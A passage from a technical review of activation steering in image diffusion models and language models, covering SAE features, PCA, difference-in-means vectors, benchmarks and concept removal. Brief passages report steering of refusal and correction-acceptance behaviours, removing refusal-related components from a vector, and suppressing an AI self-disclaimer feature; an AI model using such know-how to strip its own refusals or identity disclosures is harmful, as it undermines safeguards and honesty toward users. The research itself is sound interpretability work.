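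These gains are upper estimates, because Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5 for each case and reported the highest gain. A user would have to find the best strength without knowing the score. Choosing the best of ten also tends to give a useless direction a positive gain, since random changes raise the score at some strengths and lower it at others. If the ten gains were independent draws from a normal distribution around zero, the highest would average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The real bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring strengths produce similar pictures.

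The dense difference was tested at the same ten strengths, but that doesn't make the percentages reliable. If a random direction gained 10 thousandths under the same procedure, the best SANA-Sprint feature would gain 23.4 thousandths more than the random direction and the dense difference 28.8 more, so the ratio would be 81% instead of 86%. On Nitro, the ratio would fall from 78% to 66%. The benchmark doesn't include a random direction, so the actual correction is unknown.

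SigLIP 2 also selects the feature, scores the result and picks the strength, so any bias it has towards a feature would affect all three steps. Selecting on the gain alone can also damage the surroundings without improving the gain. In one "red dress" example, raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 didn't increase the gain but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. The benchmark doesn't measure unwanted changes inside the object, so a dress that turned red but lost its sleeves would probably score about the same as one that kept them.

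### Controls for a fair test

Steering with a random direction of the same length shows how much a change of that size alone affects the score. This baseline is easy to beat, as it was for PCA directions in the U-Net's bottleneck. A feature for some other concept is a stricter control because, like the direction being tested, it occurs in real activations.

Xu and colleagues used this stricter control in a separate experiment on removing styles. For each of ten styles, they adapted SAeUron, the removal method described earlier, to act on a single feature. With the selected settings, the intervention suppressed the style in 53.8% of cases on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro. Applying the intervention for a different style suppressed the original style in only 3.5% and 1.2% of cases. The effect was therefore specific to the feature, though the intervention often failed to remove the style.

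For a user, the most important comparison is with rewriting the prompt, since they could simply ask for a red dress. In language models, prompting outperformed the SAE steering methods on the AxBench benchmark. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the rewritten prompt had a higher gain than the best single feature on all three generators, but it changed the surroundings 1.7 to 5 times as much. Single features are therefore mainly useful for editing a picture that the user otherwise wants to keep. They change the surroundings less partly because the mask keeps the push inside the object, whatever the direction is.

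Comparing the best single feature with the dense difference tests whether the dictionary adds anything to a simple subtraction. On SANA-Sprint and SANA, the dense difference had a higher gain and changed the surroundings less. The feature's practical advantages are that it needs no picture of the target and that the user can look at the patches that led to its selection before steering.

A test should also include prompts that already ask for the target and prompts for things similar to the concept being replaced. *MidSteer* (2026) compares several ways to turn horses into motorcycles in SDXL. All of them worked on prompts for horses, but CASteer, an earlier steering method, failed when the prompt already asked for a motorcycle. It also failed on cows and altered pictures of dogs more than the other methods did.

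Comparing methods also requires a common scale, as the comparison of ELROND with SliderSpace showed. *SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) compared style methods at settings that preserved the original picture equally well, measured by the CLIP similarity between the steered and unsteered pictures. Its method, which computes a small steering code from each prompt, changed the style 33 to 80% more than a low-rank adapter at three such settings. The paper also tested a single fixed direction extracted from the method's effects on the activations. At matched preservation, this direction produced about 69% of the full method's style change, which suggests that one direction captures much, but not all, of the prompt-dependent method's effect.

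### Adding and removing with the same features

If a feature represents birds, adding it should produce birds and suppressing it should remove them. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, tested both with the same features on 20 kinds of object, using Surkov and colleagues' SAEs for SDXL Turbo.

ESSI ranks features with SAeUron's score, calculated only inside the object. It then searches for the smallest set of features that lets a linear classifier distinguish positions inside the object from those outside it nearly as well as the whole dictionary does. ESSI sets the strength using a second classifier, applied to the raw activations. For removal, it uses the weakest strength at which this classifier detects the object at no more than 5% of the positions where it did before, and for insertion, the weakest at which it detects the object at 95% of the edited positions. The search generates no new images.

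The comparison included SAeUron, which normally chooses its features and strength by generating many images. Baker tested each method's features with strengths from the classifiers and with strengths from an image search. For insertion with the image search, Baker used the negated removal strength. The insertion score is the change in an image classifier's output for the added object divided by the average change in its outputs for the other 19 objects.

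| Features and strength | Object removed | Other objects kept | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI, strength from classifiers | 67.6% | 99.0% | 1.99 |
| SAeUron, strength from classifiers | 72.2% | 97.8% | 2.59 |
| ESSI, strength from image search | 82.7% | 99.5% | 2.64 |
| SAeUron, strength from image search | 93.7% | 98.3% | 2.48 |

SAeUron removed objects better with both kinds of strength. The ranking for adding objects depended on the kind of strength, and SAeUron did not rank first with the image search. The numbers come from a single random seed, so small differences may change with another seed.

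The first row also shows that steering can change the activations without changing the picture as intended. ESSI sets the strength, up to a limit, so that the activation classifier rarely recognises the object. An image classifier still recognised the object in about a third of the pictures. Baker points out that later blocks and the prompt can restore a concept that the edited block no longer contains. A test on activations alone would therefore overstate the direction's effect on the picture.

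ESSI's main advantage is speed. Selecting features takes about 28 trillion arithmetic operations per concept, roughly 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron. However, its best removal and insertion scores depend on the image-based search for the strength, which takes about 31 quadrillion operations. With that search included, ESSI uses only about eight times fewer operations than SAeUron.

### What the automatic scores miss

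CLIP scores can stay almost the same when steering removes an object from many images, so the scores alone can make steering look ineffective. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) steered Flux-schnell to stop it drawing glasses, hats and smiles, and counted by hand how many images still showed them. At the strongest setting, the share with glasses fell from 93.2% to 52.2%, and the share with hats from 90.0% to 47.8%. The CLIP score rose only from 30.74 to 31.30 for glasses and from 31.52 to 31.96 for hats.

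The meaning of an FID score again depends on its reference set. Baker, Konovalova and colleagues, and *MidSteer* compare steered pictures with unsteered ones from the same model. In this comparison, a score of 0 means that steering changed nothing, so successful removal has to raise the score for the target concept. FID can't distinguish removing the glasses from accidentally changing the face.

A method can also get a perfect preservation score without working. Baker notes that leaving every picture unchanged would give a perfect score for keeping other objects, and that turning every picture into noise would give a perfect removal score. Baker therefore averages the two scores. The insertion score uses the absolute size of each change, so making the target object less recognisable counts the same as making it more recognisable.

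A classifier or model judge can be wrong about a new generator's pictures. The UnlearnCanvas benchmark's classifier recognised the style in only 9.9% of unedited SANA-Sprint pictures and 9.5% of unedited Nitro pictures. If Xu and colleagues had used it to measure removal, it would have counted the style as gone from about 90% of pictures before they removed anything. They and Baker trained new classifiers on pictures from the generators they were testing. Xu and colleagues also kept only ten styles that their classifiers recognised reliably before any edit.

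Judges may also rate something narrower than the label suggests. Shabalin and colleagues had Gemini judge features by the pictures that activate them, so its ratings don't show what happens when someone adds a feature. The volunteers in ELROND's study rated grids of pictures rather than single directions.

Comparing a direction with a known one for the same concept can't confirm what it controls either. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compares the *SAEdit* directions for "smile" and "anime" with its own, which come from pairs of prompts. The cosine similarities were close to zero, although the paper treats both kinds of direction as effective. If both "smile" directions do make people smile, then neither is the only one, and a low similarity to a known direction doesn't show that a new one is wrong.

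### Does one straight direction suffice?

A fixed direction can turn a bud into a rose and still fail to produce the stages in between. Suppose a concept follows the curve (z, z²) in activation space, from (0, 0) at z = 0 to (4, 16) at z = 4. The direction between the ends is (4, 16), so steering at half strength from the start gives (2, 8), but the real middle stage is at (2, 4).

Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether this happens in Flux. They chose ten concepts with five ordered stages each, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They generated images of each concept's five stages from the same starting noise, changing only the words for the stage, and recorded what block 18 added to the activation at each image position. They measured how far each intermediate stage deviated from the line between the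 first and last stages, on a scale where 0 is on the line and 1 is at right angles to it.

Every intermediate stage of every concept scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7, so the path bends considerably whether the score measures length or squared length. Butt and colleagues conclude that at most about 30% of the movement to a typical stage lies along the line. That is true if the score measures squared length. If it measures length, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees, and the part along the line is 71% as long as the whole movement.

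Some of the bending is probably due to the concepts themselves. Two of the sequences go from spring to deep winter and from the blue hour to night. Seasons and times of day are cycles, so a curved path is unsurprising. Another sequence goes from a caterpillar through a chrysalis to a butterfly, which look like different objects. Hair curliness is a fairer test because it could easily have been a single scale, and its path bent too.

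KANSteer, the method that Butt and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed direction with a curve. One small network reduces an activation x to a single number z, its position along the concept. A second network turns any position back into a point γ(z) in activation space. To steer by a strength α, the method adds

γ(z + α) − γ(z)

If γ is a straight line with direction w, the added vector is always αw, which is ordinary steering. If γ bends, the added vector depends on the picture's starting value of z. In the example above, moving from z = 0 to 1 adds (1, 1), while moving from 3 to 4 adds (1, 7). Both networks are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a flexible curve for each connection. In the second, each output number has its own curve that depends only on z.

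Training uses 800 sets of five pictures and a penalty for putting stages in the wrong order. Butt and colleagues first dropped the 1% of positions with the largest updates, which were up to 160 times as long as the median. If the updates at 0.5% of positions are 140 times as long as the rest, they account for about 99% of the total squared length, so the fit would depend almost entirely on them. Removing the largest updates during generation did not change the concept, so they seem unrelated to it.

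Butt and colleagues tested each stage on 600 new starting seeds. They chose the strength for each stage on separate pictures, which avoids the best-of-ten problem in D-Scope's benchmark. They compared the curve with a straight direction fitted to the same stages. In the table, directional CLIP is the cosine similarity between the change in the picture's embedding and the change in the prompt's embedding, so higher is better. FID measures how much the steered pictures differ from pictures generated from prompts that name the stage, so lower is better.

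| Model and test | Directional CLIP: straight | Directional CLIP: curve | FID: straight | FID: curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux-schnell, 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Flux-schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| Flux-dev | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| Flux-schnell, trained on the first three stages only | 0.050 | 0.110 | 89.1 | 61.7 |

On average, the curve did better than straight steering in every setting, including the last, where it had to extend beyond the stages used to fit it. In the example pictures, straight steering keeps the original hairstyle and then jumps to curls, while the curve passes through wavy hair. Butt and colleagues fitted the curve only on one-step pictures and reused it for the longer runs.

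Some cases differ from the averages. On one-step Flux-schnell, straight steering was better than the curve at changing the tree from spring to summer and autumn, and it changed the rest of the autumn picture less. For the full change from caterpillar to butterfly, straight steering had a directional CLIP of 0.012, against 0.108 for the curve. Straight steering had the lower LPIPS distance (0.068 against 0.229), but only because it barely changed the caterpillar.

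The curve is also far from a complete description of the concept. In the one-step model, it left 47% of the movement between stages unexplained, compared with 62% for the straight direction. For hair, a straight line captured about 75% of the variation along the learned curve, yet the straight baseline's predicted movements had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the real ones, against 0.88 for the curve. Part of this gap may therefore come from how the baseline was fitted. Steering along the best-fitting straight line through the learned curve would test this.

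Language models show a similar pattern. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that curved steering works better than straight steering where the activation space bends most. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) learns steering paths that are curved and differ from token to token.

### One fixed vector for a whole run

A fixed direction may be enough to remove a concept. Konovalova and colleagues' method, SHIFT, does this in Flux by subtracting a difference in means. They run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", and average the differences between the activations, using 20 pairs for objects and 135 for nudity. The activations come from the text tokens inside the transformer, not from image positions as in KANSteer. SHIFT also steers CLIP's summary of the prompt.

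Using the vector from the first denoising step at every step worked about as well as using a separate vector for each. Vectors from the distilled Flux-schnell also worked in Flux-dev, which takes 28 steps. On a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found 605 exposed body parts in Flux-dev's pictures without steering. Steering cut this to 152 with Flux-dev's own vectors and to 156 with those from Flux-schnell. In Flux-schnell, steering cut the count from 612 to 105, while the best method that changes the model's weights left 342.

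SHIFT's direction is fixed but its strength isn't. Two factors multiply the base strength. One is the similarity between the prompt and the concept, which switches steering off for unrelated prompts. The other comes from a linear classifier that estimates the probability p that the concept is present in the current activations. Apart from a cap and a small constant, this factor is

1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p)

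It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 9 when p is 0.9, so the push grows quickly when the concept is clearly present. Wu and Summa found that a fixed direction did worse than one that adapts to the prompt, which fits this design, although they worked on styles in a different model.

The prompt factor makes it harder to tell whether SHIFT's direction affects unrelated pictures. On 5,000 ordinary photo captions, FID rose only from 31.63 to 31.91 and the CLIP score fell from 31.59 to 31.50. But steering is weak or off for most such captions, so these scores are mainly evidence that the factor works. Without the factor, and at a lower base strength, steering left only 85 detections, with an FID of 32.3 and a CLIP score of 31.18. The direction itself does modest damage to unrelated pictures, at least by these measures.

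Related concepts changed more. When Konovalova and colleagues removed Snoopy, the CLIP score for Snoopy prompts fell from 28.01 to 14.38, while the score for Mickey Mouse prompts fell only from 26.72 to 25.46. The Mickey pictures still fitted the prompt, but steering had changed them, with an FID of 72 between the steered and unsteered pictures. SHIFT doesn't aim to keep the background or layout of a particular picture, and Konovalova and colleagues describe pixel-level control as an open problem.

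A single vector doesn't work for every model throughout a run. For generators that take no prompt, *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* uses one learned direction at the middle and late steps. At high noise, it applies a separate correction computed from the principal components of the target pictures and of the full data. Early in a run, the image positions contain almost only noise, but Flux's text tokens already contain the whole prompt, which may be why SHIFT can take its vector from the first step.

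## PCA and sparse autoencoder directions in language models

A language model such as Gemma or Llama writes text one token at a time. It keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector. The final vector at the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token. Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at one or more layers, usually at every generated token. Researchers find such vectors with PCA and SAEs, as they do for images, but the PCA methods for text usually start from labelled examples.

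### Directions from labelled pairs

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, use multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as refusing a request or accepting correction. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The program saves the activations h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ for the two texts and averages their differences over all N pairs:

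v = (1/N) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

This is a difference in means, which SHIFT uses to remove concepts in Flux. Im and Li prove that adding this vector to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. If d_i is the positive activation minus the negative one in pair i, the squared distance left after adding v is ‖d_i − v‖², and its average is lowest when v is the average of the d_i. The proof is only about activations, so it doesn't show that the model's text will change as intended.

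PCA can also combine the pairs. *Representation Engineering* (2023) scales each difference to length 1, runs PCA on the differences and keeps the first component. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering toolkit EasySteer, describe one version that runs PCA directly on the differences and another that first subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its activations, then runs PCA on the results.

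The versions look similar but can return different directions. Subtracting the midpoint turns each pair into d_i/2 and −d_i/2. These vectors already average zero, so the centring step in PCA changes nothing, and the covariance matrix is

C = (1/4N) Σ d_i d_iᵀ = ¼ (d̄ d̄ᵀ + Cov(d))

Here d̄ is the average difference and Cov(d) is the covariance of the differences. If d̄ is long compared with the variation around it, the first component points roughly along d̄. Standard PCA on the differences subtracts d̄ first, which removes what the pairs have in common and leaves only Cov(d). For example, if two pairs have differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0). The midpoint version returns the axis (1, 0), while PCA on the centred differences returns (0, 1), at right angles to the average.

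The sign of the component is arbitrary, so the program uses the labels to correct it. It projects the positive and negative activations onto v and averages each set:

proj⁺ = average of h⁺ · v, proj⁻ = average of h⁻ · v

If proj⁺ is smaller than proj⁻, it replaces v with −v. This amounts to checking that v points the same way as the average difference. Flipping the sign doesn't help when v is at right angles to that difference, because the two projections are then equal.

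Im and Li tested the methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They steered at the same layer each time and chose the steering strength using separate questions. On average across the behaviours, the steered model picked the intended answer 75% of the time with the difference in means, 57% with the weights of a linear classifier and 53% with PCA on the differences. Each question had two options, so the PCA result is close to chance.

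PCA doesn't always do worse than the difference in means. Xu, Mei and colleagues steered two models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, PCA raised multiple-choice accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7%, while the difference in means raised it to 56.8%. In the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, the two methods scored within a percentage point of each other.

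Härkönen and colleagues used PCA differently in image generators, browsing a long list of components to find out what a face generator could vary. In language models, the user chooses the behaviour first, labels determine both the data and the component's sign, and the user keeps only one component.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with SAEs, prompting and fine-tuning on a much wider range of concepts. It used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features with automatically written labels, so each concept has a feature that supposedly represents it. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses. The supervised methods learned either from all 144 responses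 or from only the 72 that included the concept.

In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 strengths. A language model judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. Wu and colleagues chose the strength on five instructions and reported the score on the other five, which avoids the inflated scores that come from choosing and reporting on the same instructions.

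They also used AUROC to measure detection, or how well each method recognises texts that contain the concept. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned changes to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
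| Full fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B only | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA (low-rank adapters) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained on the examples) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| PCA on pair differences | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA on the positive examples | 0.105 | 0.652 |
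| Linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered best, and fine-tuning came next. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to work the concept into its answers. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, probably because the larger model follows instructions better. SAEs were not competitive, and the difference in means was not much better, beating the SAE feature on only 59% of concepts.

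The way AxBench set up PCA helps explain PCA's low scores. One version subtracts the positive examples' average from each example, which removes whatever they share, including the concept. The first component then shows how texts about the concept differ from each other. SliderSpace does the same with pictures of monsters, but there the user wants those differences. The other version takes differences between randomly paired activations. Before these differences are scaled to equal length, their covariance is twice that of the activations, so the pairing adds no information about the concept.

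The SAE rows show that a feature can detect a concept well without being good at producing it. Choosing the feature that best detects the examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The linear classifier shows this more clearly, with nearly the best detection score and the lowest steering score in the table. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels often describe single words instead of broader ideas, and that this partly explains the poor SAE results.

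### Features that respond and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which make the model produce it. To tell them apart, they first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's final matrix, which turns activations into a score for every token, and list the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

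The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest. The score is

(1 − r/V) p

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. This takes one pass through the model per feature and no examples of the concept. A gradient would supply similar information, since it measures how the output responds to a small change.

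One feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. At a suitable strength, it made the model write about a girl with messy hair. In the first half of the network, most features had high input scores and low output scores, while the reverse was true in the last third. The few features that scored high on both also tended to produce companion words, as when a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

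These examples suggest that the distinction matters so much in text because the activation at one token helps to predict the next token, so a feature that represents the current word can push the model towards whatever usually follows it. In an image model, the activation at a position mainly affects the picture at that position. This may be why the SDXL Turbo features that Surkov and colleagues tested produced nearly the same content that activated them. But image models can have the problem too. D-Scope found that the pictures that activate a feature don't fully predict what its decoder direction changes.

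Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score above a threshold. The table compares their results with AxBench's figures.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
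| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter nearly doubled the score at layer 20 but raised it by only a fifth at layer 31. The rest of the improvement over AxBench predated the filtering, and Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge caused it. If repeating the experiment can more than double a score, small differences between methods on this benchmark are weak evidence that one method is better.

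The comparison also favours the filtered SAEs, because their average excludes concepts whose features steer badly, while the other methods' averages include every concept. The filter is therefore a good way to predict whether a feature will work, but it doesn't help a user whose concept has no output feature.

### Choosing and labelling features with supervision

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and replaced the automatic labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted a tag when that share exceeded a threshold. They matched features to tags by an F1 score, which is high only if the feature is active on most posts with the tag and on few others. They discarded rare tags and features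 with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches.

When they steered Gemma-2-9B with these features, the scores for several forums were about level with LoRA's on AxBench. Prompting still did better, but the judge marked steering nearly as high for including the concept, so steering lost mainly on fluency and on following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a controlled way of damaging the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

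The SAE scores match LoRA's, but they aren't directly comparable because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and the SAEs on forum tags. The tags seem easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The selection also needs a large labelled collection, so only the SAE's training is unsupervised. Encouragingly, Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the method on one layer and seven forums, then also tested it on another layer and four more forums.

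Surprisingly, features from the pipeline steered almost as well without the output score filter. The tags may explain this. A feature that stays active through much of a post about baseball probably represents the topic rather than the current word, so it is less likely to push the model towards a companion word such as "lenses".

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting only the features with the highest statistical scores makes steering less effective than it could be. Features with directions similar to these often steer about as well, and adding them can recover parts of a concept that feature splitting has divided among several features.

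Searching too narrow a range of steering strengths can also make features in late layers look useless. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) searched for the strength at which each selected feature takes effect in a model with 9 billion parameters. The strength needed was above the search's maximum for 2.7% of the features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36.

### Labels that hold at only one strength

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering at one typical strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) instead tests many strengths and compares steering with one feature, several features together, and random directions that change the activations by the same amount.

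In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature is most active on text where the model says it is an AI, so its label is "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity. Adding the feature at a strength of 1,000 removed them, although its label suggests it should have produced more. At 500, about a third of the length of a typical activation, the model switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher. In Gemma-2-2B, subtracting a similar feature replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". The Gemma switch was clean, but only a minority of the Qwen answers were fully coherent, and a search of Qwen's 50 top-ranked features found no other coherent switch. This doesn't show that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text already breaks down at the strengths that change its style.

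Three Qwen features with nearly perpendicular directions all related to philosophical or wondering language. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and car instructions intact, but subtracting all three turned these texts into grammatical sentences with empty placeholders where the ingredients and tools should be. A strict check found placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions disturbed the activations equally, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the damage.

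Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that common checks for broken text, which look for loops and unusual length, detected no failures in some settings where word variety had fallen to a third of normal. Steering with a random direction also reduced word variety, by about a third.

A difference in means can also mix several concepts, since it contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) splits such a vector into parts with a small SAE. The method pairs each positive activation with the most similar negative one in its batch and trains the SAE on the differences between them. The decoder has no bias and the data isn't centred, so the SAE rebuilds each difference entirely from its decoder directions. Centring would remove the average difference, as it does in PCA.

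Hiramatsu and colleagues label each part by steering with it and having a language model compare the answers with unsteered ones. The labels therefore describe each part's effect on the output, which avoids the problem that Arad and colleagues identified. In one test, they built a vector using unsafe answers as positive examples and safe answers as negative ones. It contained parts related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. ELROND also trains SAEs on vectors that represent changes, but Hiramatsu and colleagues use a much smaller dictionary because they expect few concepts.

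### Activation transport

Some methods work on both language and image models. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, start from two sets of examples, such as toxic and harmless sentences, or prompts with and without a style. For each neuron separately, they sort its activations on the two sets and fit a straight line from one sorted list to the other:

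T(a) = ωa + β

Adding a difference in means is the special case ω = 1. Suppose a neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on the first set and 3, 5 and 7 on the second. The means differ by 4, and adding 4 gives 4, 5 and 6, which have the right mean but half the spread. The fitted line, 2a + 3, gives 3, 5 and 7. Matching the spread should keep the activations within the range that later layers normally receive. The method fits the layers in order, so each fit accounts for the changes made to earlier layers.

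The strength λ runs from no change at 0 to the full change at 1:

a' = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

In Gemma-2-2B, the full change cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56%, and a difference in means with the same layer-by-layer fitting cut it to 0.54%. The two methods were also almost equal in Llama 3 8B, so the extra flexibility didn't help reduce toxicity, but it did make the strength easier to set. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma towards seven concepts, the fitted lines worked best near a strength of 1, the difference in means near 2.5 and a classifier's direction near 5.

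The same procedure worked for images in a four-step version of SDXL and in Flux-schnell. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted the lines to 2,048 photo captions with and without added words for styles such as anime or watercolour. On SDXL, the share of pictures that CLIP classified as having the chosen style rose from about 12% to 95% at full strength, while the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. The method also removed a pink elephant that the model generated even though the prompt said there was none. Full strength worked best in both image models, as it had in the language models.

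This consistency is useful because a raw strength such as ELROND's 40 doesn't carry over to other representations. But activation transport needs example prompts for a named concept, so it doesn't discover directions that nobody has thought of. *LinEAS* (2025) trains the lines for all layers jointly, using one loss, and also applies them to both kinds of model.

### Language models that denoise text

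Masked diffusion language models generate text more like image generators make pictures. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several denoising steps, and each position can use information from both sides. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that a single difference-in-means direction can steer these models, mostly through the early denoising steps, but that it didn't reliably transfer to a model that writes one token at a time. Early steps also mattered in the image results, where moving objects worked only early in the run.

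SAEs also work in diffusion language models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) adds a feature's decoder direction at every denoising step, either at all positions or only at those being updated. When it replaced activations in the early layers of the diffusion model Dream with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions sometimes improved. This effect was weak or absent in the ordinary language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Activations depend on how much of the text is still masked, so *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trains its SAEs on activations from the whole range of masking rates. SAeUron similarly trains its SAEs across noise levels in images.

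Masked diffusion models can be used to test the explanation for Arad and colleagues' result. They fill in a token at its own position instead of predicting the next one. If input features differ from output features because of next-token prediction, the two should coincide more often in masked diffusion models.

### How the image results compare

The methods rank similarly for images and text. Prompting and a difference between averages both produced the target better than a single SAE feature did, on D-Scope's benchmark and on AxBench. SAE directions scored higher than PCA directions on AxBench and when ELROND restored variety to SDXL-DMD, but neither comparison tested PCA under its best conditions.

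The main advantage of steering over prompting in images is harder to obtain in text. EasySteer lets users steer only chosen tokens, much as a mask selects part of an image, but an answer doesn't divide into subject and surroundings the way an image does. In AxBench, stronger steering always made the answers follow the instruction less well, regardless of the steering method.

Finding directions without labels is also less established for text than for images. Training an SAE needs no labels, but the best results came from features chosen by their effect on the output or by human tags. For PCA, AxBench tested only one direction per named concept, so it does not show whether the leading components of a language model's unlabelled activations would give users a useful list of directions to browse, as they did in StyleGAN.

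## Gradient decomposition in language models

ELROND finds unnamed variations by comparing pictures generated from the same prompt. A language model also gives different answers to the same prompt, because each word is sampled from the model's probabilities. In principle, the same method could find the main ways those answers differ, without labels or contrasting prompts.

### What a direct copy would compute

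Copying the image method directly would mean sampling two answers to a prompt, taking the gradient of the second answer's loss with respect to a representation of the prompt, repeating this for many pairs, and decomposing the gradients with PCA or an SAE. The representation could be the embedding of one prompt word or the residual stream at a middle layer. The residual stream is closer to the image version, because an image model's text embedding already reflects the surrounding words, whereas a language model starts from the same vector for a word in every prompt.

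For an answer with words y_1 to y_T, the usual loss is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The calculation is simplest for an answer of one word, y. Let J be the Jacobian of the model's scores for every word in its vocabulary with respect to the prompt representation h. Let p be the list of predicted probabilities, and let e_y be a list with 1 for the word y and 0 for all the others. The gradient is then

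g = Jᵀ(p − e_y)

This has the same form as ELROND's gradient, with the difference between prediction and answer as the residual. The first answer does not appear in the formula, because p already describes all the answers the model could give. If the second answers are random draws from the model, e_y averages p, so the gradients average zero and their covariance is

C = JᵀΣJ, with Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ

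Σ is the covariance of e_y, and diag(p) is a matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. ELROND's gradients have this covariance, up to a factor of 4, only approximately and only at the highest noise level. For the first word of a text it is exact. Each later word adds a similar term, averaged over the words that could precede it. C is the Fisher information matrix. For a small change δ to h, ½δᵀCδ is approximately how far the distribution of answers moves (its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original). PCA on the gradients would therefore rank directions by how strongly they alter the model's answers, which is a sensible criterion for steering.

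The weakness is in Σ, because words are discrete. Similar shades of grey have similar pixel values, but e_y for "film" is as far from e_y for "movie" as from e_y for "cabbage". Suppose a model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly". A two-way choice with probability q contributes q(1 − q) to the variance, times a factor for how strongly h influences it. Before applying that factor, the choice of opening contributes 0.25, while a choice between helping and declining contributes 0.0475 if the model declines one time in 20. If h influences both equally, the meaningless choice has about five times the variance and comes first in PCA. The Jacobian doesn't filter it out, since a prompt can easily control how an answer begins.

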